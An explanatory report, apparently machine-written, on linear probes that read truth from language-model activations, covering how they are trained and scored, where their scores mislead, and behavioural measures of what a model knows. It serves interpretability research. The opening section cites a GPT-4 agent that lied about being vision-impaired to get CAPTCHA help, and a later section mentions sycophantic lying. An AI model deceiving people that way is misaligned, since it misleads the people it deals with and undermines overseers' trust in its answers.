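# Linear probes for factual knowledge in language models: what their scores mean when a model knows only some of the facts

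## What it means to read a fact from a model's activations

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on the internal numbers of a neural network, to find out what those numbers reveal about the network's input. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, described the method for image-recognition networks. They compared probes to thermometers: a researcher can place many of them at different points, and taking the readings leaves the network as it was. Researchers have since turned the method on language models, the systems behind chatbots, and on factual sentences in particular. When a model processes "The Sun is a star", do its internal numbers show that the sentence is true? A probe's score on many such sentences looks like a measure of what the model knows. It is harder to interpret than that, mainly because most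 models know some of the tested facts and not others. ("Knows" is shorthand here, usually for completing a prompt with the right answer.)

People want such readings to catch a model's errors and to find information it may have but leave out of its answers. In *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026), probes detected errors better than methods that sample from the model's outputs in all twelve combinations of model and dataset, by at least 0.367 on a scale where guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. As an example of withheld information, *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) cites an agent built on GPT-4 that got a person's help with a CAPTCHA by claiming to be vision-impaired, after writing in its scratchpad that it should not reveal it was a robot. Questioning such a system is a poor check because its answers are what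 is in doubt.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words, punctuation marks or pieces of words. In an example from Keller and Eisenmann (2026), *Understanding Large Language Models*, one common tokenizer cuts "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". The model replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers learned in training, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers, each with two parts. Attention moves information from earlier tokens into later ones, so the vector for "bat" can lose its animal features if "baseball" came earlier in the text. A feed-forward network then processes each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for every possible next token.

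A layer does not overwrite the vector it receives. It computes an update and adds it, so that the vector for a given token after layer $\ell$ is a running total:

$$h_\ell = h_0 + u_1 + u_2 + \dots + u_\ell$$

Here $h_0$ is the starting vector and each $u$ is one layer's update. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. The stream has hundreds of coordinates in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. An activation, or hidden state, is the value of the stream for one token at one layer. A short sentence in a 28-layer model therefore yields well over a hundred activations, and anyone probing the model must first choose which to read.

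Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, illustrates a minimal pair with "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet." The two sentences, one true and one false, share a subject and a template and differ in one content word. He swaps a word instead of inserting "not" because negation lengthens the sentence and leaves its own trace in the activations, which would mix with any trace of truth.

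In these models, the activations over a token depend only on that token and the ones before it. The activations over "The", "Sun", "is" and "a" are therefore identical in both sentences at every layer. The activations first differ at "star" and "planet", but partly because the words themselves differ, regardless of which sentence is true. The full stop is a better place to look. Both sentences end with it, and its vector at layer 0, before any layer has processed it, is the same in both. Any difference at later layers comes from information that the model computed and moved there.

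An experiment by Marks and Tegmark supports reading activations at the end of a statement. They gave a model a prompt that ended by asking whether a statement was true, and ran it once with a statement that Toronto is in Canada and once with a statement that Chicago is. They then copied single activations from the Toronto run into the Chicago run and checked whether this made the model more likely to answer TRUE rather than FALSE. Activations over the end of the statement and its punctuation were among those that had this effect.

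### A weighted sum with a threshold

A linear probe multiplies each coordinate of an activation by a weight, adds up the results, and compares the total with a threshold:

$$s = w_1h_1 + w_2h_2 + \dots + w_dh_d, \qquad \text{label "true" if } s > c$$

The researcher learns the probe's weights and the threshold $c$ from sentences already known to be true or false, while the model's own weights stay fixed. Suppose, unrealistically, that activations had only two coordinates. The activation over the full stop is (2.5, 1.0) for the star sentence and (1.1, 1.6) for the planet sentence, and training has set the probe's weights to 1 and −0.5. The star sentence then scores 2.5 − 0.5 = 2.0, and the planet sentence scores 1.1 − 0.8 = 0.3. The probe labels both correctly if the threshold is 1, but wrongly labels the planet sentence true if the threshold is 0.

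The classifier is kept simple because a powerful one could do much of the computation itself, and its success would then be weaker evidence about the activations. Alain and Bengio make a related point by comparing an image of a lion with a dump of the file's raw bytes. The bytes contain at least as much information, but only the image helps a person standing in front of the lion. A linear probe tests for information in a form that is easy to use. The lion file contains all the information needed, but nothing in the sentence "The Sun is a star" settles whether it is true, so the model has to supply that from what it learned in training. Reading truth from the activations may therefore reveal what the model knows.

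Linear probes are crude, and their success was not guaranteed. People sometimes argue that linear readings must succeed because the residual stream is additive, but the essay *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* rejects this argument, since each update depends on earlier ones in non-linear ways. The case for linear probes has to be empirical, and for truth it is fairly good. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell built an early truth classifier as a small neural network with three hidden layers, as *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) recounts. Later work found that the extra layers add little. In the twelve comparisons in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable*, the scores of a neural network and a linear probe never differed by more than 0.01.

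*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) stresses in its glossary that probing is correlational. Even a high score shows only that activations vary with truth. An intervention like the Toronto swap is needed to show that the model's output depends on the difference.

### Accuracy and AUC

Accuracy is the share of sentences that a probe labels correctly. It depends on the threshold, so it doesn't directly measure how well the scores separate true sentences from false ones. Here are invented scores for three minimal pairs, starting with the one above.

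| Pair | True sentence | False sentence |
|---|---|---|
| The Sun is a star / planet | 2.0 | 0.3 |
| The capital of France is Paris / Lyon | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| The chemical symbol for gold is Au / Ag | 0.3 | −1.2 |

With the threshold at 0, the probe gets all three true sentences right but only one of the three false ones, an accuracy of 4 in 6. Moving the threshold to 1 raises accuracy to 5 in 6. Adding 5 to every score and leaving the threshold at 0 would lower it to 3 in 6, although the probe would separate the sentences just as well.

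The AUC, or "area under the curve", avoids this. It is the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores above a randomly chosen false one, with a tie counting as half. The three true and three false sentences form nine pairs, and each pair earns a point if the true sentence scores higher. The true sentences scoring 2.0 and 1.1 are above all three false ones, so they earn 3 points each. The one scoring 0.3 ties with 0.3, is below 0.7 and is above −1.2, so it earns 1.5. The total is 7.5 out of 9, an AUC of 0.83. Perfect separation gives 1, and scores unrelated to truth give 0.5 on average. The curve in the name plots correct detections against false alarms as the threshold moves. Medicine also uses the AUC to judge diagnostic tests, and *Bayes' theorem, the ROC diagram and reference values* credits Hanley and McNeil with showing in 1982 that it is equivalent to a standard statistic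 computed from ranks.

In each row of the table, the true sentence scores higher than its false partner, so the probe would get a perfect score on a test of which sentence in each pair is true. Its AUC is lower because AUC also compares sentences about different facts, such as the gold sentence and the one about Lyon, and therefore requires scores on a common scale across facts.

At layer 0 the full stop has the same vector in every sentence, so every comparison is a tie. Ties count as half, which makes the AUC exactly 0.5, and Vicidomini uses this as a check. When he removed the full stop and read the last word instead, the layer-0 AUC averaged 0.534 across six models. No layer had computed anything yet, so the small excess over 0.5 can only have come from the words themselves.

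### Value, truth and familiarity

"Probing for knowledge" covers several different measurements. Some authors use "probe" to mean asking the model a question, such as testing whether it fills the gap in "Barack Obama was born in ___" with "Honolulu". *Probing Across Time* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) counts this as a behavioural probe, as opposed to a classifier trained on activations. An important difference among trained probes is whether the target is a fact's value, a statement's truth or the model's familiarity with a subject.

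Reading a value means recovering an attribute that the text has not yet mentioned, such as a person's birthplace, from the activation over the subject's name. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, looked for a linear map that would turn the activation for "Miles Davis" into the model's prediction of "trumpet", and that would also work for other musicians. For almost half of the 47 relations they tried, the map matched the model's prediction more than 60% of the time. For others, such as a company's chief executive, it did poorly even though the model answered correctly. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, trained similar maps on more data. On facts that three models knew, the maps ranked the right answer first out of the whole vocabulary 53 to 55% of the time, compared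 with 14 to 18% for always guessing the most common answer.

A truth probe classifies a complete statement as true or false. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, did this with unambiguous statements, and by Keller and Eisenmann's account their classifier reached 94% accuracy from layer 12 of Llama-3-8B. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) offers one possible explanation for why a model trained to predict the next word would separate true statements from false ones. If true statements tend to appear near other true statements, tracking whether the text so far is accurate helps to predict what comes next. Their one-layer toy model first memorized individual facts and only later separated true from false along a line. If larger models learn in the same order, a truth reading for a fact the model never learned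 has little basis.

Familiarity concerns only the subject of a fact. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) counted an entity as known if a model got at least two of its attributes right, and as unknown if the model got them all wrong. It found directions in the activations that respond to one group and not the other, such as to LeBron James but not to an invented player named Wilson Brown. Strengthening the "unknown" direction made one small chat model refuse almost every question about unfamiliar entities. *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token* (Gottesman and Geva, 2024) used a probe on an entity's name alone to estimate how accurately a model would answer questions about that entity.

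Familiarity is easy to confuse with truth because models make more mistakes about obscure subjects. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) measured the two separately in four Polish models. Linear probes distinguished well-known entities from fabricated ones with an AUC of 0.99 to 1.00. Distinguishing correct from wrong answers about well-known entities was harder, and the probe reached an AUC of 0.93.

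The Sun pair shows how the three kinds of reading differ. A familiarity reading over "Sun" and a value reading are each identical in both sentences, because they are taken before "star" or "planet" appears. Used as a truth detector on minimal pairs, either would score exactly 0.5. Only a probe applied after the final word can distinguish the sentences. From here on, the report is mainly about truth probes of this kind, and "probe" on its own means one of them.

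### A probe at 0.80 and a model that can produce a third

A probe might reach an AUC of 0.80 on held-out facts (facts not used to fit it) even though the model, when prompted, can produce only a third of them. That score seems too low for a good probe, yet too high given how few of the facts the model can produce. Vicidomini's results are similar. Qwen2.5-1.5B correctly completed 64 of 200 prompts (32%) from CounterFact, a collection of factual statements that includes such facts as the mother tongues of minor historical figures. A probe on the same model scored 0.854 on 250 pairs from CounterFact and 0.989 on 45 pairs of common facts that the model reliably reproduces.

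The probe may be weak. On those CounterFact pairs, Vicidomini's trained probe scored 0.854, while a single direction he computed at the same layer without training a classifier scored 0.792. Both measurements used the same model, so any score depends at least partly on the probe, and a better probe than his might have scored higher.

Alternatively, the model may not have learned the facts, and the probe may already be reading all the factual information in the activations. No choice of probe weights can recover a fact that the model never learned, so the scores for statements about such facts would be noise.

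A probe may also score well by detecting differences between true and false sentences that have little to do with knowledge of the particular fact. Such differences are common, and the most obvious is that true sentences tend to be more probable as text. On Marks and Tegmark's sentences about which country a city is in, the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigned to a sentence correlated with its truth at 0.85. On the same sentences with "not" inserted, the correlation was −0.63. A probe that detected probability instead of truth would do well on the plain sentences and badly on the negated ones, and a researcher who tested only the plain ones would not notice.

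A weak probe lowers the score and a leaky test raises it, so a result that looks reasonable can have both faults. The figure of one third is also uncertain. Vicidomini counted a fact as known only if the model gave the right answer within eight tokens. He calls the result a lower bound because a model may know a fact and still continue the sentence some other way.

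## How a truth probe is trained and tested

To produce a score such as Vicidomini's 0.854, a researcher writes the statements, picks a token, records activations, fits the probe's weights, picks a layer, and scores held-out facts. A mistake at almost any step can raise the score without improving the probe. Most of these mistakes are easy to fix, but published papers do not always fix them.

### Writing the statements

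True and false statements should differ in truth and in as little else as possible. For each large city on a list, Marks and Tegmark made one true sentence naming its country and one false sentence naming another country. They drew each wrong country in proportion to how often it was the right one, so "China" ends roughly as many false sentences as true ones. Suppose they had picked evenly from all countries, and the list had 100 cities in 50 countries, with 20 of the cities in China. "China" would then end 20 true sentences and only about 2 false ones, so a probe could do well on those sentences by recognising the word.

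That removes one clue in the wording, but others remain. A classifier that sees only the words can measure how well those clues together predict the labels. Ambiguous statements can be mislabeled, which usually lowers the probe's score rather than raising it. Marks, who speaks Spanish, removed statements about Spanish words with more than one good translation from a set of statements about word meanings. He and Tegmark also used only facts that their models very likely knew.

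### Choosing the token

CounterFact, the dataset used to get the 0.854 figure, does not specify what follows the answer word. Each researcher therefore has to choose whether to end the sentences on the answer word or on a full stop, which is the same in both sentences of a pair.

Vicidomini measured how much the full stop matters by comparing a trained probe with an untrained axis, the single direction along which the two activations in a pair differ most across all pairs. The probe–axis gap is the probe's held-out AUC minus the axis's. With the full stop, the gap averaged 0.094. Without it, the average fell to 0.016, and the gap was exactly zero in one model and negative in another. A researcher who left out the full stop would have concluded that the axis captures nearly everything a linear probe can detect about truth.

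Vicidomini blames the answer word, which he thinks takes up a single direction of its own. That is plausible, but a gap can shrink either because the axis improves or because the probe gets worse. The axes he computed with and without the full stop also pointed more than 60 degrees apart. Marks and Tegmark ran into the same problem when they took activations over the last word. The main pattern was sometimes the word itself, and sentences ending in "China" clustered together whether they were true or false.

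Reading the activation at the full stop only partly solves this problem, because attention can copy the word "planet" there as easily as it can copy a judgement about the sentence. The layer-0 check will not reveal this, because the model has not copied anything at layer 0. A researcher therefore still has to balance the false answers. In LLaMA-2-70B, Marks and Tegmark found information about the whole statement at the full stop for the city sentences but not for the Spanish ones, so a low score there may only mean that the information is somewhere else.

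### Fitting the weights

The researcher runs every statement through the model and stores the activation at the chosen token in each layer. For Vicidomini's 250 CounterFact pairs and Qwen2.5-1.5B, that gives 500 activations per layer with 1,536 coordinates each. Many researchers then subtract the average activation from each one. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) computed this average from the training statements alone, so that the test statements could not influence the probe.

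The usual way to fit the weights is logistic regression, which converts the probe's weighted sum into a probability that statement $i$ is true:

$$p_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h_i + b)}}$$

Here $w \cdot h_i$ is the weighted sum of the activation's coordinates, and $b$ is a constant that does the job of the threshold. A total of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a total of 2 gives 0.88. Fitting means finding the $w$ and $b$ that make the following loss as small as possible:

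$$L(w,b) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\Big] + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

The label $y_i$ is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. The first part is an average penalty, which is larger when the probe is confident and wrong. If the probe gives a statement a 0.88 probability of being true, the penalty is 0.13 if the statement is true and 2.13 if it is false. The second part, called regularisation, penalises large weights, and the researcher sets its strength $\lambda$. Poulis and colleagues ran 1,000 steps of a standard optimiser with weight decay, which also keeps the weights small.

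Regularisation matters because these probes have far more weights than training statements. Each of Vicidomini's fits on the CounterFact pairs used 400 statements, so finding weights that give each statement a chosen score means solving 400 equations in 1,536 unknowns. A solution exists for any set of scores, and so for any labels, even random ones, unless one statement's activation is an exact linear combination of the others. A linear probe can therefore classify its training statements perfectly even if the model has no information about truth.

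If one probe separates the training statements, infinitely many do, and without regularisation none of them is the best. Doubling the weights and the constant of such a probe always lowers the first part of the loss, so training would keep increasing the weights without limit. The regularisation penalty prevents this and selects one solution. Whether that solution has anything to do with truth has to be judged by how well it classifies other statements.

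### Scoring unseen facts

The simplest way to test a probe is to hold out some of the facts during training. Poulis and colleagues trained on 70% of their statements and tested on the other 30%. Cross-validation is better for smaller datasets. The researcher divides the facts into, say, five groups called folds, trains a probe on four, tests it on the fifth, and repeats this until each fold has been tested once. Every statement then has a score from a probe that wasn't trained on it.

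Both members of a minimal pair have to go into the same fold. Vicidomini's reason is that splitting them would leak their shared topic. The usual worry about leaks is that they inflate the score, but here the effect can go either way. Write the two activations, measured from the average, as $m + \delta$ for the true sentence and $m - \delta$ for the false one, where $m$ is what they share. Suppose the true sentence is in the training set and the false one is in the test set. Fitting the true sentence adds a multiple of $m + \delta$ to the weights, which changes the false sentence's score in proportion to

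$$(m+\delta)\cdot(m-\delta) = \lVert m \rVert^2 - \lVert \delta \rVert^2$$

If the sentences share more than they differ, the false sentence's score rises and the AUC falls. If the differences are greater, its score falls and the AUC rises because the probe was trained on that fact.

Repeating the same fact with the same label can inflate a probe's test score. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, had a language model rewrite a correct and an incorrect answer to each of 500 medical exam questions in four styles, from textbook prose to internet slang. A probe trained on the textbook version of a correct answer could recognise the same answer in slang, so they tested only on facts that did not appear in training in any style. To estimate the uncertainty of their scores, they resampled whole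 facts rather than single sentences, because two sentences about the same fact are not independent evidence.

### Choosing the layer

A 28-layer model has 29 places to fit a probe, counting layer 0. Reporting only the best of the 29 scores overstates performance on average, because the scores are noisy. With 45 true and 45 false statements, the AUC of a worthless probe varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of roughly 0.06, so the best of 29 independent attempts would average about 0.62. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so the attempts aren't independent, which reduces the bias but doesn't remove it.

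Nested selection keeps the test facts out of the choice of layer. The researcher sets aside the test fold, divides the remaining facts again, and uses only those to find the layer with the best score. The researcher then tests the probe at that layer once on the test fold. The chosen layer may differ from fold to fold.

Published studies are often less strict than this. Mishra and colleagues chose the best layer for each model and style using the test set, so their AUCs are probably a little high. When they tried other rules for picking the layer, the average loss from a change of style stayed between 0.080 and 0.160. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) picked the layer where the average activations for true and false statements were furthest apart relative to the spread within each group. This avoids a search over probe scores but still uses the labels, so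 it is safe only if the test facts are left out.

A probe's good score on one kind of statement may not mean that its layer is a good choice. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Poulis and colleagues' probes were almost perfect on simple statements about cities from layer 4 onward. But at layers 4 to 10, when the statements were negated, the same probes almost always ranked false ones above true ones.

Vicidomini's account of how he chose the layer is inconsistent. He writes that he chose it on the training folds, but he defines the result he tests as the highest held-out AUC over all layers. He also ran a permutation test, which estimates how high that maximum gets by chance. The test randomly swaps the labels "true" and "false" within each pair to make them meaningless, then repeats the whole procedure, including the search over layers, and records the best AUC. He did this 200 times for the axis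 on his 45 pairs of common facts. With the randomly swapped labels, the best AUC averaged 0.588 and was below 0.664 in 95% of runs, compared with 0.938 for the real labels.

None of the 200 random runs reached 0.938, so the estimated p-value is (0 + 1)/(200 + 1), or about 0.005, the smallest that 200 runs can produce. Luck and the search over layers therefore don't explain the axis's score. Scores near 1 vary less than scores near 0.5, so picking the highest of them raises the result less. Subtracting the 0.088 by which the random runs exceeded chance would therefore correct the axis's AUC by too much.

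A probe can pass the permutation test by detecting differences in wording rather than truth, because shuffling the labels removes every systematic difference between the true and false sentences. For example, if sentences ending in "China" were nearly always true, a probe could get a very low p-value by learning that pattern.

### Control tasks

Two other checks measure how well a probe scores when its labels are random or the model is untrained. Mishra and colleagues trained probes on shuffled labels and got an average AUC of 0.488 on unseen facts. Bao and colleagues kept the correct labels but randomized the weights of Llama-3.1-8B. On statements about classes of animals, logistic regression scored 0.50 on the random model, compared with 1.0 on the real one. An axis computed from the difference between the average activations for true and false statements scored slightly higher on the random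 model, at 0.58. These results suggest that the high scores depend on what the model learned in training, which includes a lot about words as well as facts.

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) examined how much of a probe's success could come from memorising words. Their probes used activations from ELMo, a 2018 language model, to label each word in a text as a noun, a verb or one of 43 other categories. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random category that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can do well on this task only by memorising each word's category.

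On the real task, a linear probe was right 97.2% of the time and a small neural network 97.3%. On the control task, where the categories were random, the linear probe was right 71.2% of the time and the network 92.8%. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between real and control accuracy selectivity. It was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the network, which is a good argument for keeping probes simple. Even linear probes need caution, though, because scoring 71.2% on random categories takes a lot of memorising.

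Selectivity also changed the comparison between layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). The probe may have been more accurate on the first layer only because words are easier to identify from that layer.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises this method, arguing that the control task may be close to trivial because a lookup table with no trained weights solves it optimally. The table gives each word the category it had in training and gives new words the most common category. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), accuracy on a control task dropped substantially when the activations came from a randomly initialised model. Control accuracy therefore depends on the activations as well as the probe, and subtracting it can penalise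 a model for keeping words distinct.

The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a control task as one that assigns random labels to inputs, but it omits that the labels must carry over from training to test. Hewitt and Liang's labels belong to words that appear again in the test, so memorising them helps. If every statement instead gets its own random label and the test facts are new, even a very powerful truth probe will score about 0.5. The 0.488 that Mishra and colleagues obtained is therefore a check for leaks, not a measure of selectivity. A closer equivalent for truth probes would give each answer word a random label, so that every sentence ending in "France" counts as true and every sentence ending in "Japan" as false, and then test on new cities. A high score would show that the probe can easily use the identity of the answer.

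### Learning a relation instead of recalling a fact

A probe can score well on new facts by using patterns that run through a whole relation, such as "native language" or "manufacturer". Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, showed how strong these patterns can be. They studied methods that use training facts to find a better prompt for each relation, then test the early language model BERT on other facts. With the best of these prompts, BERT got 48.6% right on a standard benchmark, compared with 31.1% with handwritten ones. No fact was in both the training set and the benchmark, but the higher score still doesn't establish that BERT knew more than the handwritten prompts had revealed, because the gain may come from patterns in the training facts.

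Zhong and colleagues then tried to predict the benchmark answers from the training facts without using a language model. Always giving a relation's most common answer was right 17.3% of the time. A simple classifier that also used the words in the subject's name was right 24.6% of the time. It reached 62.0% for manufacturers, because many product names include the maker, such as Chevrolet Impala. Some relations also had one dominant answer. French was the answer to 60% of the native-language questions, and Antarctica was the answer to 72% of those about continents.

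They also divided the benchmark by difficulty. The easy part contained 10,546 facts that simple or largely untrained models could predict after seeing the training facts, and the hard part contained the other 23,493. The best trained prompts beat the handwritten ones by 34.1 percentage points on the easy facts (75.6% against 41.5%) and by 8.7 on the hard ones (33.0% against 24.3%). Some of the improvement is probably better recall, but the gain was largest on the facts that least required it. Even the gain on the hard facts is uncertain evidence of recall, because a better predictor might have guessed some of those too.

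Truth probes have the same weakness as these methods, which read a fact's value. A probe trained on sentences about native languages can score well by favouring those that end in "French", if French is more common among the true ones. Marks and Tegmark's way of choosing false answers deals with that. It does not help with "The Chevrolet Impala is made by Chevrolet", where the repeated name makes the sentence look true even to someone who has never heard of the car. A model could represent the repetition without having learned the fact, and a probe could rely on that. One defence is to report results for hard facts separately, as Zhong and colleagues did. Another is to test the probe on a relation where the shortcut does not exist.

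### Transfer to other topics and tasks

Marks and Tegmark set the pattern for such tests by training probes on comparisons of two numbers, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", and testing them on the statements about Spanish words. They tried three ways of fitting the probe, and all three gave accuracy above 95% in LLaMA-2 models with 13 and 70 billion parameters. The two sets of statements share almost no content, so memorised answers and matching names can't explain the high accuracy.

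The truth probes might be detecting how probable the text is, since truth and text probability had a correlation of 0.95 on the Spanish statements. To test this, Marks and Tegmark trained further probes on passages that made no factual claim and ended in either a very likely token or an unlikely one. These probes also did well on the Spanish statements, but they did worse than chance on datasets where the true sentences tend to be less probable, so the two kinds of probe had learned different things. All the statements were simple and uncontroversial, so it is still hard to tell whether the truth probes detect what is true or what is widely believed.

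Bao and colleagues trained a linear probe on simple factual statements and then used it to judge Llama-3.1-8B's answers to trivia questions. The model answered 55.3% of the questions correctly. The probe accepted 80.3% of all the answers, and 64.1% of those it accepted were correct. It clearly transferred to some extent, but it was a weak filter. These figures imply that it accepted nearly two thirds of the wrong answers, though a stricter threshold would have rejected more.

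How well a probe transfers also depends on the kind of truth. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) compared definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical truth. Probes generalised well across most of these but failed on two kinds of lying, including sycophantic lying, which means saying something false to please the user. Probes trained on all the kinds together did well on all of them. A shared direction may therefore exist even when transfer fails, because a probe trained on one kind of statement may learn a direction that works only for that kind. A measure of similarity between two probes' directions predicted almost perfectly how well one probe would do on the other's statements.

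A probe trained on easy statements can score poorly on harder ones about the same facts. Poulis and colleagues used statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of cities. A probe trained on lists of two cities scored an AUC of 0.57 on lists of five. Its scores began to fall at three cities, where the model has to count instead of checking whether both cities match. A probe trained on lists of five scored 0.82 on lists of that length. The model's activations evidently had information about the longer lists that the first probe missed, so that probe's low score is poor evidence of what the model knows. A change of subject was less of a problem. A probe trained on one-step sums like "37 + 15 = 52" averaged 0.96 on simple city statements, including negated and combined ones.

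### Transfer to other wording

Poulis and colleagues also tested prompts that placed "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it. For simple facts, the direction of a probe trained on these prompts was nearly at right angles to that of a probe trained on the bare statements. Probes trained on the bare statements also lost much of their accuracy at some layers when applied to the prompts. The prompts ended in a colon and the bare statements in a full stop, but ending both in a full stop made little difference. Removing "Answer" and keeping only the question before the statement brought the probe's direction close to that of the bare-statement probe again. A plausible explanation is that the model prepares a reply when the prompt calls for one, so the activation reflects the upcoming reply as well as the statement.

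The medical study by Mishra and colleagues is useful because it changed one thing at a time. They asked four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters whether an answer was medically correct, and read the activation at the end of the question. Probes trained on textbook prose averaged an AUC of 0.775 on new facts in the same style. The average fell by 0.095 in the other three styles, and telegraphic clinical notes were the hardest for all four models. Training on a mixture of all four styles recovered 0.061 of that drop. Moving to new medical specialties lowered the AUC by only 0.031. They contrast these modest losses with a 2025 study by Haller and colleagues, which found that small changes to a sentence's surface form could make truth probes fail.

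A language model had written the restyled answers, so Mishra and colleagues also tested the probes on 84 questions that patients had posted online. The probes scored 0.695 and 0.680 on the two larger models, but only 0.606 and 0.542 on the two smaller ones. Patient forum questions differ from exam questions in more than style, so these scores do not isolate the effect of wording.

Switching to another set of exam questions lowered the scores more. The average AUC fell by 0.12 on medical questions from the general benchmark MMLU and by 0.21 on MedMCQA, a collection from Indian medical entrance exams. Rewriting 100 MedMCQA questions in the format of the training set barely changed the AUC (0.561 before, 0.559 after), which rules out question format as the main cause. By elimination, Mishra and colleagues suspect the way the examiners wrote the wrong answers. The models may also know fewer of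 the facts in MedMCQA. Either cause would lower a transferred probe's score, so telling them apart requires a separate measurement of what each model knows.

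## How to measure from behaviour whether a model knows a fact

Researchers usually test what a model knows by asking it questions, and the result depends on whether the questions test recall or recognition. Recall means producing a fact unaided, and recognition means picking the right answer from a set of options. A truth probe is applied to a sentence that already contains an answer, so its task is closer to recognition, but researchers tend to compare its score with a measure of recall.

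### Filling in a blank

*Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019) introduced LAMA, an early benchmark for recall. It defines a model as knowing a fact if the model can fill the gap in a sentence such as "Dante was born in ___". LAMA uses one handwritten template for each relation, and the model ranks about 21,000 single-token words as candidates for the gap. The model passes if the right word ranks first once any other valid answers are removed. The benchmark leaves out facts with answers longer than one token.

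The largest part of LAMA has 34,039 facts from 41 relations. BERT-large got 32.3% of the facts right. Always giving each relation's most common answer would have scored 22.0%, so some of BERT-large's correct answers may be guesses.

Testing with a single template can also miss facts that the model knows. One of LAMA's facts is that Francesco Bartolomeo Conti was born in Florence. BERT-large ranked Rome first and Florence second, with log probabilities that were equal to one decimal place, so it failed. Across all the facts, the right word was among its top ten about 60% of the time. Petroni and colleagues argue that their scores are a lower bound on what a model knows, because another template might have worked. They don't account for correct guesses, which raise the score.

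### The greedy know-rate

The 32% know-rate for Qwen2.5-1.5B (64 of 200 CounterFact prompts) comes from a similar test that used free completion instead of a fixed list of words. Vicidomini had the model generate at most eight tokens by greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. He counted a fact as known if the continuation began with the right answer or contained it after a space, ignoring capitalization.

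Another random draw of 200 prompts would give a slightly different rate, with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.32 \times 0.68}{200}} \approx 0.033$$

or 3.3 percentage points. The rate for the whole of CounterFact could therefore plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 38%. That is a wide range, considering that the know-rates of Vicidomini's 14 models only run from 26% to 42%. Testing every model on the same prompts, as his fixed random seed suggests he did, would make comparisons between models somewhat more precise.

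Some biases would also remain in a larger sample. Eight tokens hold more text in some models than in others, and some models take longer to reach the answer. Vicidomini therefore avoids comparing know-rates across model families, and expects the biases to cancel within a family. That expectation is less convincing when a family includes both a base model and a chat version, because chat training changes how a model continues a sentence.

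He calls the know-rate a lower bound, but it can also overstate what the model knows. The string match accepts "Nigeria" when the answer is Niger, and it gives full credit for a lucky guess of "French" as someone's mother tongue. His evidence that the model knows the 45 common facts in his control set is weaker, because the check he describes was informal and covered only a handful of prompts.

A know-rate of 32% could mean that the model always produces about a third of the facts and never produces the rest, or that it would produce every fact under about a third of possible wordings of the prompt. These cases are very different for a probe, and one greedy answer per fact isn't enough to distinguish them.

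### SliCK: asking the same question 170 times

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) needed to know which facts were new to Google's PaLM 2-S before they trained it further. They used a method they call SliCK to sort questions from EntityQuestions, a dataset built from a database of facts.

Each SliCK prompt starts with four example questions with answers, about the same relation as the test question, which show the model what kind of answer to give. For every test question, SliCK uses ten random sets of four examples and collects one greedy answer and 16 random samples with each set. The samples are drawn at a temperature of 0.5. Temperature, written $T$, controls how random the sampling is. At $T = 0$ the model always takes the most probable token, and at $T = 1$ it samples from its own probabilities. At $T = 0.5$ the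 ratio between any two tokens' probabilities is squared, which favours the more probable one.

The basic quantity is the fraction of correct answers $a$ to a question $q$. If $g_j$ is the greedy answer with example set $j$, and $s_{jk}$ is the $k$-th sample with that set, then

$$P_{\text{Correct}}(T{=}0) = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10}\mathbb{1}[g_j = a], \qquad P_{\text{Correct}}(T{>}0) = \frac{1}{160}\sum_{j=1}^{10}\sum_{k=1}^{16}\mathbb{1}[s_{jk} = a]$$

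where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the answer matches and 0 if it does not. These two numbers determine the category. The last column of the table gives the accuracy on each category after Gekhman and colleagues had fine-tuned the model on other facts, in their natural mix, and stopped at the best point.

| Category | Greedy answers | Sampled answers | Share of EntityQuestions | Accuracy after fine-tuning |
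|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | all correct | any | 24% | 98.0% |
| MaybeKnown | some correct | any | 23% | 67.6% |
| WeaklyKnown | none correct | at least one correct | 17% | 14.1% |
| Unknown | none correct | none correct | 36% | 1.8% |

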